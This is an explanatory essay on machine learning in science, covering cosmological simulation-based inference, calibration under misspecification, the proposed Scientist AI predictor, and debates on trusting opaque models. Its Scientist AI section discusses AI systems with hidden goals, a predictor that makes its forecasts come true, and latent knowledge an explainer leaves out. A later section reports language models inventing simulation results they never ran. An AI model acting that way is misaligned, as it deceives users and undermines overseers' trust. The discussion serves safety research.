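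The best available substitute for the sky is a simulator that another team built. The CAMELS project has used several codes to run more than 15,000 simulated universes, according to *One latent to fit them all* (2025). Single stars and black holes are far too small to simulate in a box hundreds of millions of light years across, so each team writes its own recipes for how exploding stars and growing black holes heat and expel gas. These recipes can give very different results. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (Nagamine, Oku and colleagues, 2026) compares a new simulator, CROCODILE, with an established one, IllustrisTNG. The gas reduces a common measure of small-scale clumping by up to 27% in the standard version of IllustrisTNG, but by only a few percent in CROCODILE.

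They then applied a network introduced in *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (2026) to CROCODILE without retraining it. The network had learned from IllustrisTNG to estimate Ωm and σ8 from the positions, velocities and number of galaxies. On 201 CROCODILE universes with varied parameters, its typical error was 0.132 for Ωm and 0.124 for σ8, compared with 0.035 and 0.093 on new IllustrisTNG universes. On the CROCODILE universes, always guessing the average would have been about as accurate for both parameters.

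The network's stated uncertainties did not grow to match its errors. The table gives the ratio of its typical error to its stated uncertainty, which should be about 1.

| CROCODILE universes | Ωm | σ8 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 with standard settings | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 155 with varied settings and no more galaxies than in the training data | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| All 201 with varied settings | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The last row leaves out the three worst universes for each parameter, where the error was more than 30 times the stated uncertainty. Including them raises the ratios to 7.5 and 16. A team that had tested the network only on CROCODILE's standard settings would have found it well calibrated.

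The largest errors in Ωm came from the 46 universes with more galaxies than any IllustrisTNG universe. In several of these the true Ωm was between about 0.35 and 0.5, but the network estimated 0.07 to 0.12, and in one case it gave an impossible negative value. Nagamine and colleagues found the probable cause by changing a setting that raised the number of galaxies from about 5,100 to 9,200 without altering the cosmology. The network's estimate of Ωm fell slightly, and its estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89, a change of 2.5 times its stated uncertainty. The same effect apparently drives the Ωm estimate towards zero when the number of galaxies is far beyond the training range.

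An applicability domain like those that chemical regulators require would have excluded these 46 universes. Astronomers know how many galaxies they have observed, so a program could abstain whenever the number exceeds 24,396, the most in any training universe. But the network would still be badly overconfident about σ8 in the universes the program accepted (second row of the table).

Training on more varied data seems to help networks transfer to other simulators. Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026), in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs*, trained networks on Astrid, a simulator whose universes vary more in their number of galaxies. One network estimated Ωm mainly from the galaxies' velocities along the line of sight. Its 68% intervals contained the true value in 66% of new Astrid universes and 49% of IllustrisTNG universes, and its 95%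 intervals contained it in 92% and 84%. The network was still overconfident, but much less so than the one tested on CROCODILE. Nagamine and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison by de Santi and colleagues in which a network trained on Astrid also worked on other simulators, while networks trained on IllustrisTNG or SIMBA, a third simulator, did not.

One of Baldwin and colleagues' networks was nearly calibrated on every simulator, with typical errors between 0.97 and 1.10 times the stated uncertainty. It used the galaxies' positions without their velocities or any links between neighbours. Its estimates were wrong by 37% to 47% on average, little better than always guessing the average Ωm of the training universes.

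### Why more data can make a wrong posterior narrower

A simulator is misspecified when no hypothesis it can represent is true. Every simulator of galaxies leaves something out. For example, *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026), which studies hydrogen absorption in the light of distant objects, notes that its simulations do not vary the history of how the gas between galaxies was heated and ionised. A network trained on them therefore has no examples of other histories to learn from.

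More data normally concentrate the posterior on the true parameters if the simulator is right. If it is wrong, they concentrate it on the pseudo-true value, which is the parameter value that brings the simulator's predictions closest to the real data. The posterior narrows in either case because Bayes' rule only compares the available parameter values with one another, so a value that explains the data badly can still receive nearly all the posterior probability if the others are worse. A posterior over theories stated in words would have the same problem if the true theory were not among them.

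Suppose the true Ωm is 0.30, and the simulator omits an effect that makes every region of the sky look as if Ωm were 0.32. Each region gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors are independent across regions.

| Regions observed | Stated uncertainty | Bias divided by stated uncertainty | Chance that a 95% interval contains 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 1 | 83% |
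| 400 | 0.005 | 4 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 20 | Practically 0 |

The bias is the same in every row, but with more data the stated uncertainty becomes too small to cover it. Running more simulations would not remove the bias either, because that only brings the network closer to the simulator's own posterior.

When a simulator is wrong, the error in the inferred parameters can also depend on the inference method. Kelly and colleagues generated 100 values with changing volatility and no correlation between successive values. They fitted a model with constant volatility and a correlation set by a parameter between −1 and 1, for which the sensible answer is 0. Neural posterior estimation gave a value close to 0, but a related method, in which the network learns the likelihood instead of the posterior, gave a value at the edge of the allowed range. They note that there is not yet a theory of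 how such neural methods behave when the simulator is wrong.

### Bayesian neural networks on changed inputs

Bayesian neural networks made posteriors more conservative in Delaunoy's tests, where the simulator stayed the same. They might also help with unfamiliar data, since the sampled networks can give different predictions there, like those in an ensemble.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that Bayesian averages of neural networks can do worse than a single ordinary network. In one case, a Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network on ordinary photographs, but on heavily pixelated versions it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the single network.

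Images of handwritten digits illustrate their explanation. The corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. The weights that multiply these zeros have no effect on the network's answers, so the training data contain no information about them. Their posterior is therefore the same as their prior, and each sampled network gives them random values. If noise brightens the corners of a new image, these weights turn it into random signals. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so a single network ignores the corners. The sampled networks have the same problem whenever a linear relation among the inputs holds throughout the training data but not in new data.

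This failure differs from misspecification because the Bayesian average includes the single network that performs well. The posterior has stayed too wide in directions that the training data did not constrain. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps the weights small in those directions, and it improved accuracy on changed inputs. The prior works if inputs that never varied during training are irrelevant, but a new kind of signal in a galaxy survey might be relevant.

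The problem has persisted in later work on images. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) found that the most faithful sampling of the posterior generally did worst on corrupted photographs, while an ensemble of ordinary networks beat two newer sampling methods at every level of corruption. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on the new inputs, so that uncertainty grows far from the training data. They report much better uncertainty estimates, but their method is for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. A change of simulator can also alter that relation, so that similar-looking galaxies may come from universes with a different Ωm.

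### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to test whether the simulator can reproduce the observation. A researcher draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new data and compares them with the real data. This would expose the mismatch in Kelly and colleagues' example, because the fitted model produces data with a variance of at least 1, while the true process has a variance of about 0.0007. Other tests measure the distance between the distributions of real and simulated data.

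Such tests work only if the mismatch is visible in the data. They could not detect the omitted effect in the Ωm example, because a simulated universe with an Ωm of 0.32 looks exactly like the real one. That simulator would not be misspecified under the formal definition in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025), since one of its parameter values reproduces the distribution of the data.

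Another approach is to give the network only features that the simulator reproduces well. Kelly and colleagues describe a version by Huang and colleagues that learns such features by penalising any distance between their real and simulated values during training. This assumes that the remaining features still carry enough information about the parameters and that the simulator relates the two correctly. Galaxy velocities are a plausible choice in cosmology, because they depend on the gravity of all matter and less directly on how the simulator models gas. However, using only velocities discards information. Baldwin and colleagues' velocity-based networks had an average error of about 18% on new Astrid universes, compared with about 10% for networks that also used the positions of neighbouring galaxies. The velocity-based networks' coverage on IllustrisTNG shows that using velocities does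 not remove the problem completely.

Researchers can also model the simulator's error. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* does this, assuming that some corruption makes the real data differ from the simulator's but doesn't change what the parameters mean physically. Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, offer intervals that are valid even when the simulator is wrong, but only for the parameter value that brings the simulator closest to the data. In the Ωm example, the guarantee would apply to 0.32 rather than to the true Ωm.

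Training on several simulators makes the network less dependent on any one set of recipes. *One latent to fit them all* uses four CAMELS simulators to build a common description of how gas affects the distribution of matter, and *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE* (2025) also works with several. This approach assumes that the real universe lies within the range the simulators cover. Nagamine and colleagues warn that this range may be narrower than it appears. IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid all tie the winds that blow gas out of galaxies to large-scale properties of the galaxy or its surroundings, and their developers tuned them to similar observations. The simulators could therefore share errors, as networks trained on the same data do. CROCODILE sets its winds from the local density and temperature of the gas, but nobody has tested whether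 training a network on both CROCODILE and IllustrisTNG makes it more reliable.

If the tests fail, cosmologists can fall back on larger scales, where gravity dominates and the recipes matter little. Observations at those scales have already determined the main parameters to within a few percent. But cosmologists would then lose the additional small-scale information that new surveys are designed to collect.

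### A legible simulator behind an opaque network

A simulation takes too many steps for a person to check, so it is opaque in Humphreys's sense. But people can read its equations and recipes, criticise them and change them one at a time, which they cannot do with the network's weights. This allowed Nagamine and colleagues to add galaxies without changing the cosmology and see how the network responded.

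A simulator also makes predictions that can be tested without the network. IllustrisTNG predicts 15% to 22% more hydrogen absorption close to galaxies than CROCODILE does, and astronomers have measured such absorption around real galaxies. Carefully comparing the predictions with these measurements could provide evidence against one set of recipes before anyone relies on a posterior from a network trained on it.

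## The Scientist AI proposal and predictors that answer in words

A network trained on simulated universes can estimate only the parameters that its simulator varies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability of any claim people can state in words and explain its estimates in words too. In the original version, a world model generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions.

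Their main motive was safety. They worry that AI systems trained to imitate people, or to win their approval, may acquire goals that nobody intended. A Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning it would report probabilities without choosing its answers to bring about any outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design. It contains definitions, informal arguments and proofs but no experiments. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists medicine and climate change among the fields in which the system could suggest hypotheses.

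### Separating facts from claims

The central component is a neural network called the Predictor, or Q. It takes a context x and a statement y, and outputs a probability that y is true. Training pushes this output towards the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

where P₀ is the prior and D_n is a dataset of n records. The prior covers causal models, which specify how each event depends on others, and might favour models with short descriptions.

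Ordinary text is a poor dataset for this purpose because it mixes true and false claims, so a process called contextualisation sorts it first. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results become factual records. Everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. For example, the record "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is true even though the claim it reports is false. The truth of the claim itself becomes a latent variable, which means that nobody has observed it directly and the Predictor has to infer its probability.

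Suppose a new drug has a 20% prior chance of lowering blood pressure, and a journal article is six times as likely to report an effect when the drug works as when it doesn't. An article reporting an effect raises the odds that the drug works from 0.25 to 1.5, or a probability of 60%. A second, independent report of the same reliability would raise the probability to 90%, but a press release that only copies the first article should leave it at 60%. A language model trained to predict text learns how often people make a claim, whereas the Predictor has to learn how their claims depend on the truth.

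Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, because a system with influence can become accurate by making its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

An honest forecast can still change what it predicts. The design therefore looks for a value q that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing q. Suppose health officials respond to forecasts of an outbreak, so that publishing a probability of q reduces the true probability to 0.8 − 0.6q. Publishing 80% would lower the true probability to 32%. Only a forecast of 50% would remain correct after publication.

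### How the Explainer works

The Predictor can answer a question directly, with a single calculation by the network, or by averaging over possible explanations. For the slower method, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help to settle the question. The Predictor gives the probability of each statement, and the program samples whether the statements are true and averages the answers that follow. With one statement z, the average approaches

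Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | x, not z)

If a chemist asks whether a new substance is highly toxic to fish, for example, the Explainer might propose the statement "the substance reacts with proteins". The Predictor might give this statement a probability of 70%, and give high toxicity a probability of 90% if the statement is true and 20% if it is false. The overall probability of high toxicity would then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. The program can repeat this with other sets of statements and average the results.

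The Explainer also helps train the Predictor. Whenever a record reports that somebody made a claim, the Explainer has to include a statement about whether the claim is true, so the Predictor is also trained to judge claims whose truth appears nowhere in the data.

### What the explanation makes legible

The system can return the proposed statements with its answer, as an explanation trace. In the 2025 version, Bengio and colleagues envisaged letting users ask for a deeper justification of each argument, as scientists do when they review each other's work.

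A trace would let the chemist check the arithmetic and find the statement she disagrees with. If she has found by measurement that the substance does not react with proteins, she can set that statement to false, and the answer falls to 20%. She can also design an experiment to test the statement. A single confidence score, like those from AlphaFold, does not allow this.

The trace shows the structure of the argument but does not explain where the 70%, 90% and 20% came from. The Predictor supplied all three, and people cannot follow how it computed them. If the chemist asks why the substance probably reacts with proteins, the Explainer can propose further statements, but their probabilities also come from the Predictor.

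Bengio and colleagues reply that an explanation would break the rules of probability if it did not support its conclusion, and that training penalises such inconsistencies. If the Predictor's direct answer were 30% and the explanation implied 69%, one of them would have to be wrong. However, wrong answers can also be consistent. If the Predictor gave protein reactivity a probability of 10% instead of 70%, the formula would give 27%, and a direct answer of 27% would agree with it. A mistake in the Predictor can affect both the explanation and the answer, just as AlphaFold's structures and confidence scores can be wrong together.

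The Explainer may also leave out something important, such as the fact that the body converts a chemical into a toxic quinone. The trace will then look complete to anyone who does not already know this. The network might even use the missing information without being able to express it in words. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out of a network "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design solves it only partly.

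### "Unknown" and "noprediction"

One of the design's two kinds of refusal is the answer "Unknown", which means that the probability of a statement is not close to 0 or 1. For example, a program could label statements with a probability above 95% "True", those below 5% "False" and the rest "Unknown".

This label does not separate noise from ignorance, and it hides reliable probabilities that a user could act on, such as a 30% risk of lung cancer. The system should therefore report the probability as well as the label.

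"Noprediction" means that the system withholds the probability because releasing it seems too dangerous. The developers first specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the program asks the Predictor how likely H is with and without the release, and withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

Here logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and α is a threshold that the developers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without the answer were 5%, the difference in log-odds would be 2.1, so releasing the number would make the odds of harm about eight times higher.

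Either kind of refusal can apply to a statement without the other. For example, the system might be 99% sure that a recipe for a toxin works and still withhold the answer, and it can safely give a probability of 50% for a coin toss.

The rule responds to relative increases in risk. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while one that raises the probability of the same harm from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second, even though the first causes harm in an extra 0.09% of cases and the second in an extra 10%. A rule based on expected losses, like Chow's, would rank the second answer as worse.

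The harm estimate comes from the same Predictor, so if the network has not learned that a substance is dangerous, it will underestimate the harm from explaining how to make it. The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe option, although a doctor treating a poisoned patient may need that answer urgently. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

Neither refusal applies when the probability is a bad approximation. If the posterior is 80% and the network outputs 40%, the user sees an ordinary "Unknown". Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and abstention when approximation error is large, but measuring that error is a separate problem. They suggest asking the Predictor about the posterior, for example whether it lies between 20% and 40%, though the answer would depend on the same network.

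### Epistemic caution

Epistemic caution is their formal standard for avoiding unjustified confidence. For a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a question if either of these holds:

- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ;
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) > ρ.

At ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%.

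| Predictor's probability | Posterior probability | Failure of caution? |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 88% | Yes |
| 96% | 92% | No |
| 3% | 12% | Yes |
| 94% | 60% | No |
| 97% | 97%, but the statement is false | No |

The last two rows show how limited the standard is. An error of 34 percentage points does not count if the Predictor stays just below 95%. A confident falsehood does not count either if the posterior is equally confident, because the definition compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the truth.

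Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of questions on which the Predictor fails approaches zero as training continues. At ρ = 0.1, every failure involves a gap of more than 5 percentage points between the Predictor and the posterior, so if such gaps become rare, failures do too. However, the proof assumes the hard part, which is that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask.

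The result is also an average over questions, like conformal prediction's coverage, so the remaining failures could all be in the same new area of research. Bengio and colleagues compare this to well-established theories that turn out to be wrong when experiments reach previously untested conditions.

Researchers cannot normally count these failures because the exact posterior is too hard to compute, though they could in small artificial worlds where the posterior is known. In the real world, they can compare the Predictor's probabilities with outcomes, which tests calibration instead.

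### What the argument assumes

The posterior can be wrong if there are too few data or the prior is poor. Bengio and colleagues rule out misspecification by assuming that at least one causal model in the Predictor's range is correct. They defend this assumption by arguing that words, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific theory. That makes it more plausible than the same assumption about a simulator of galaxies. But even if the range includes a correct model, a simpler wrong theory can have a higher posterior probability when data are limited, and a network with limited computing power may never find the correct one.

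They also assume that causal mechanisms stay constant over time, meaning that every future event shares its mechanism with some past event. This is reasonable for the laws of physics, and it still allows observed relationships to change. For example, a causal model that includes hospitals' financial incentives could explain with one mechanism why the ECG network's risk scores related differently to recorded heart rhythms in San Diego and Sweden. But if the data contain nothing about those incentives, the prediction for San Diego could still be wrong even if the assumption is true.

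The safety theorem is about hidden goals. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after the harm check, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how closely they fit the training target and prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines. The bound is useful only if C × R is small, and neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

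Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 people only after the Predictor has wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000). They give this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors in networks often have a common cause. One false belief, such as "flattery never harms anyone", could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share might then be closer to 1%.

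The safety claim does not cover deliberate misuse or unintended errors caused by too little data or computing power, so it excludes most of the failures in weather, chemistry and medicine. The networks that predicted Hurricane Lee would weaken, for example, were wrong because their training data contained no strong tropical cyclones, not because they had a hidden goal. For failures like this, users would have to rely on the argument that the Predictor is accurate, which holds only with enough data and computation.

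Much of the engineering is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to approximate the posterior efficiently with calibrated uncertainty. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. They also do not plan to start from an existing language model.

### Language models on scientific claims

Existing language models provide the closest available evidence on how well a network can judge statements in words, although they are trained differently. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six of them on two sets of scientific questions. In SciFact, a system decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In PubMedQA, it answers a medical question with "yes", "no" or "maybe" after reading a research paper's abstract.

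Each language model split a claim or question into conditions, typically two to four. A separate network then scored how strongly each sentence of evidence supported or contradicted each condition, and fixed rules turned the scores into an answer. This resembles the Scientist AI design, except that one network proposes the statements and another judges them.

The confidence score was the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition, so it could not distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. For example, scores of 0.95 for support and 0.94 for contradiction give the same confidence as scores of 0.02 and 0.01.

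The table compares the error rate when the system answered everything with the rate when it answered only the most confident 80%.

| Language model | PubMedQA, all | PubMedQA, 80% | SciFact, all | SciFact, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 46.3% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 61.9% | 60.0% | 50.6% |
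| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 66.3% | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 65.6% | 60.5% | 50.6% |

Abstention reduced the error rate on SciFact by 9 to 11 percentage points but increased it on PubMedQA for all six models. Discarding a random fifth of the PubMedQA questions would have left the error rate about the same, so at this threshold using the confidence score was worse than abstaining at random. Abdaljalil and colleagues nevertheless conclude that abstention substantially reduces errors on both datasets. The error rate may fall if the system abstains much more often, but their averages over all levels of abstention are unreliable. They report an average error of 83% to 84%, instead of 100%, for a version that got every SciFact claim wrong.

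The SciFact test also cannot measure how well the full system recognises sufficient evidence. A version that skipped the evidence check and fell back on a non-committal answer scored 100%, which implies that "not enough information" was the right answer to every claim in the test. The full system therefore found support or contradiction in about 60% of cases where the evidence was insufficient.

When the researchers stopped splitting the questions into readable parts, accuracy on PubMedQA rose to 55%, from 35% with GPT-5.2 and 37.5% with Mistral Large. One likely reason is that the system answered "no" if the evidence seemed to contradict any critical condition. If the checking network wrongly detects a contradiction for 20% of conditions, a question with two independent conditions gets a false "no" 36% of the time.

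These results are little evidence of whether language models can recognise their own limits, because the confidence came from the checking network. In an earlier study cited by Abdaljalil and colleagues, Bingbing Wen, Bill Howe and Lucy Lu Wang (2024) examined the models' own behaviour and found that abstention on science questions varied considerably with the model, the type of question and the wording of the prompt.

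### Language models and Bayes' rule

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models can update probabilities correctly. The researchers first checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50% should be willing to pay $1.10 for two bets that together always return $1, which guarantees a loss. The test used 30 sets of related questions about future events, ten for each of three rules of probability. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the models broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

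The difference matters for a Scientist AI because its Predictor would answer each question without any memory of earlier ones. It could not use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, as these models apparently did. However, its training would penalise inconsistency, which ordinary language-model training does not do directly.

To test updating, Filbry and colleagues invented five worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave a model the prior, the exact probabilities linking proteins to results, and the results so far, and asked for the posterior. They measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

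KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the correct probability of each hypothesis and q is the model's. This penalises a model heavily for discarding a hypothesis too early. If the correct probabilities of two hypotheses are 70% and 30%, an answer of 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.02, and an answer of 99% and 1% has a divergence of 0.78. The researchers also had the models play Twenty Questions with 40 animals, and compared each posterior with the one implied by the model's own probabilities for the answers.

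They tested five models without step-by-step reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 35B and two versions of Gemma 4. By the end, all five gave the right protein or animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. With reasoning on, the three newer models made almost no errors on the simpler protein worlds, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the exact program. In Twenty Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

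In a harder version of the protein worlds, no formula gives the answer, so a program has to estimate it by simulation. Models without access to code recognised this, but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. Without code, a model could describe a sensible method and still invent the numbers, so a readable explanation is better evidence when a program has carried out the steps and recorded them.

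These tests measure coherence and calculation, not calibration. A forecaster who gives rain 30% and no rain 70% every day is coherent, but poorly calibrated if it always rains. The protein test also leaves out much of the difficulty of real science, because the researchers told the models how likely each result was under each hypothesis. In the drug example, this would mean telling the Predictor that the article is six times as likely to appear if the drug works as if it doesn't, which it would otherwise have to infer from the records of who said what. Stronger models have since replaced those in both studies, so current error rates may be lower.

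## Whether tested reliability can stand in for understanding

Even a system that explains itself in words, like the proposed Scientist AI, would take its probabilities from an opaque network. A chemist who used it would still have to decide whether a good test record is reason enough to believe the answers. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about this, and much of the dispute is over what we can infer from a test record about cases unlike the ones tested.

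### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long relied on treatments that they know are effective but can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain.

Doctors have also relied on theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of supplements that researchers expected to protect them. They developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

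Some bioethicists conclude that doctors should treat an opaque predictor like a drug, testing it for a specific use and restricting it to that use. The OECD's principles for chemical models are similarly permissive, requiring a mechanism only "if possible". On the bioethicists' view, a doctor who prefers a readable model to a more accurate opaque one puts patients at risk, and some authors call that preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer readable systems anyway, which gives designers a reason to build them. Suppose an opaque system detects 90 of 100 cancers and a readable one detects 85. If doctors act on 60% of the opaque system's warnings and 80% of the readable one's, they treat 54 of the 100 patients when using the opaque system and 68 when using the readable one.

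The comparison with drugs is also limited because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, while an accuracy test only measures whether predictions match outcomes under existing care. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have withheld the care that kept them alive. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

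Defenders of validation reply that the network's predictions were good for the question its developers had tested, and that the mistake would be to use them for a different one. The randomised trial of ECG warnings avoided this problem by testing the effect of issuing the warnings. Without such a trial, someone has to know about the intensive care to recognise that the network is being used for a question it wasn't tested on.

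### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a general account of justified trust, which they first developed for simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. The drinker can expect this without knowing how the machine works.

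Goldman's theory does not require the drinker to have any evidence that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require such evidence, because scientists have to defend their methods to one another. They describe four sources of it:

- verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result;
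- the history of which techniques have succeeded and failed;
- expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the range of results that scientists will accept.

To illustrate robustness, they describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One followed individuals, and the other modelled travel between populations. The two agreed closely on when infections would peak. The population model had 5% to 10% more people falling ill, which its developers attributed to its assumption that people mix evenly.

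Each source of evidence needs support of its own. Agreement between two models, for example, is weaker evidence if they share an error. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and denies that accuracy alone amounts to reliability. The main example is a 2016 network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on the ranking measure used for the ECG network. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that the score still gives no reason to believe someone is a criminal because of their face, since crime depends on laws and social conditions. For Durán, a reliable model must also use concepts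 that fit the relevant science, and other researchers must have had a chance to criticise it.

These requirements still depend on understanding, because judging whether faces could reveal criminality takes knowledge of crime. Durán asks for understanding of the subject rather than of the network. Requiring a model to fit existing science could also count against real discoveries, such as the signs of a person's sex that a network found in retinal photographs.

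Durán adds that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Its American record therefore could not establish that it was reliable in those countries, although disagreement with doctors does not prove that the system was wrong.

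### Predictions that only suggest where to look

Duede argues that opacity does no harm when a network suggests a hypothesis and scientists establish it by other means. In one example, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. They then formed a conjecture from the three measurements that contributed most to the network's accuracy. After finding counterexamples, they corrected the conjecture and proved a theorem, using a proof that does not depend on the network.

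In Duede's other example, a network predicted the locations of aftershocks with a ranking score of 0.85, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that explained nearly all the variation. Geophysicists can test a theory based on these quantities against earthquakes without referring to the network.

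Duede accepts that opacity matters when the network's output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure. It can also matter in a search, because a network that selects some leads rejects others. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering networks to decide which particle collisions to record. The detectors register 600 million collisions a second and keep about 100. If a network discards signs of a new particle, no later test of the recorded data will reveal the error.

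Keeping a random sample of the collisions would help only with common errors. If the physicists kept one random collision per second, and the interesting kind happened once per second, they would wait an average of 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, to catch one.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions such as bail and medical treatment should rely on models people can read. Her central claim is that such models are usually as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so, when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a person's age and number of past offences.

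One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. This simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It also gives fewer opportunities for typing errors. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one.

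But COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, because it is secret rather than complicated. Rudin says it would probably be readable if the company published it. Her work on electrical failures in New York City is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

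Rudin also objects to adding a second model to explain an opaque one. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, and if it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. Saliency maps can mislead too. In her example, the maps for one photograph highlight nearly the same areas as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a transverse flute. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with an AI system more accurate. An explanation could improve their accuracy and still give a false account of the network.

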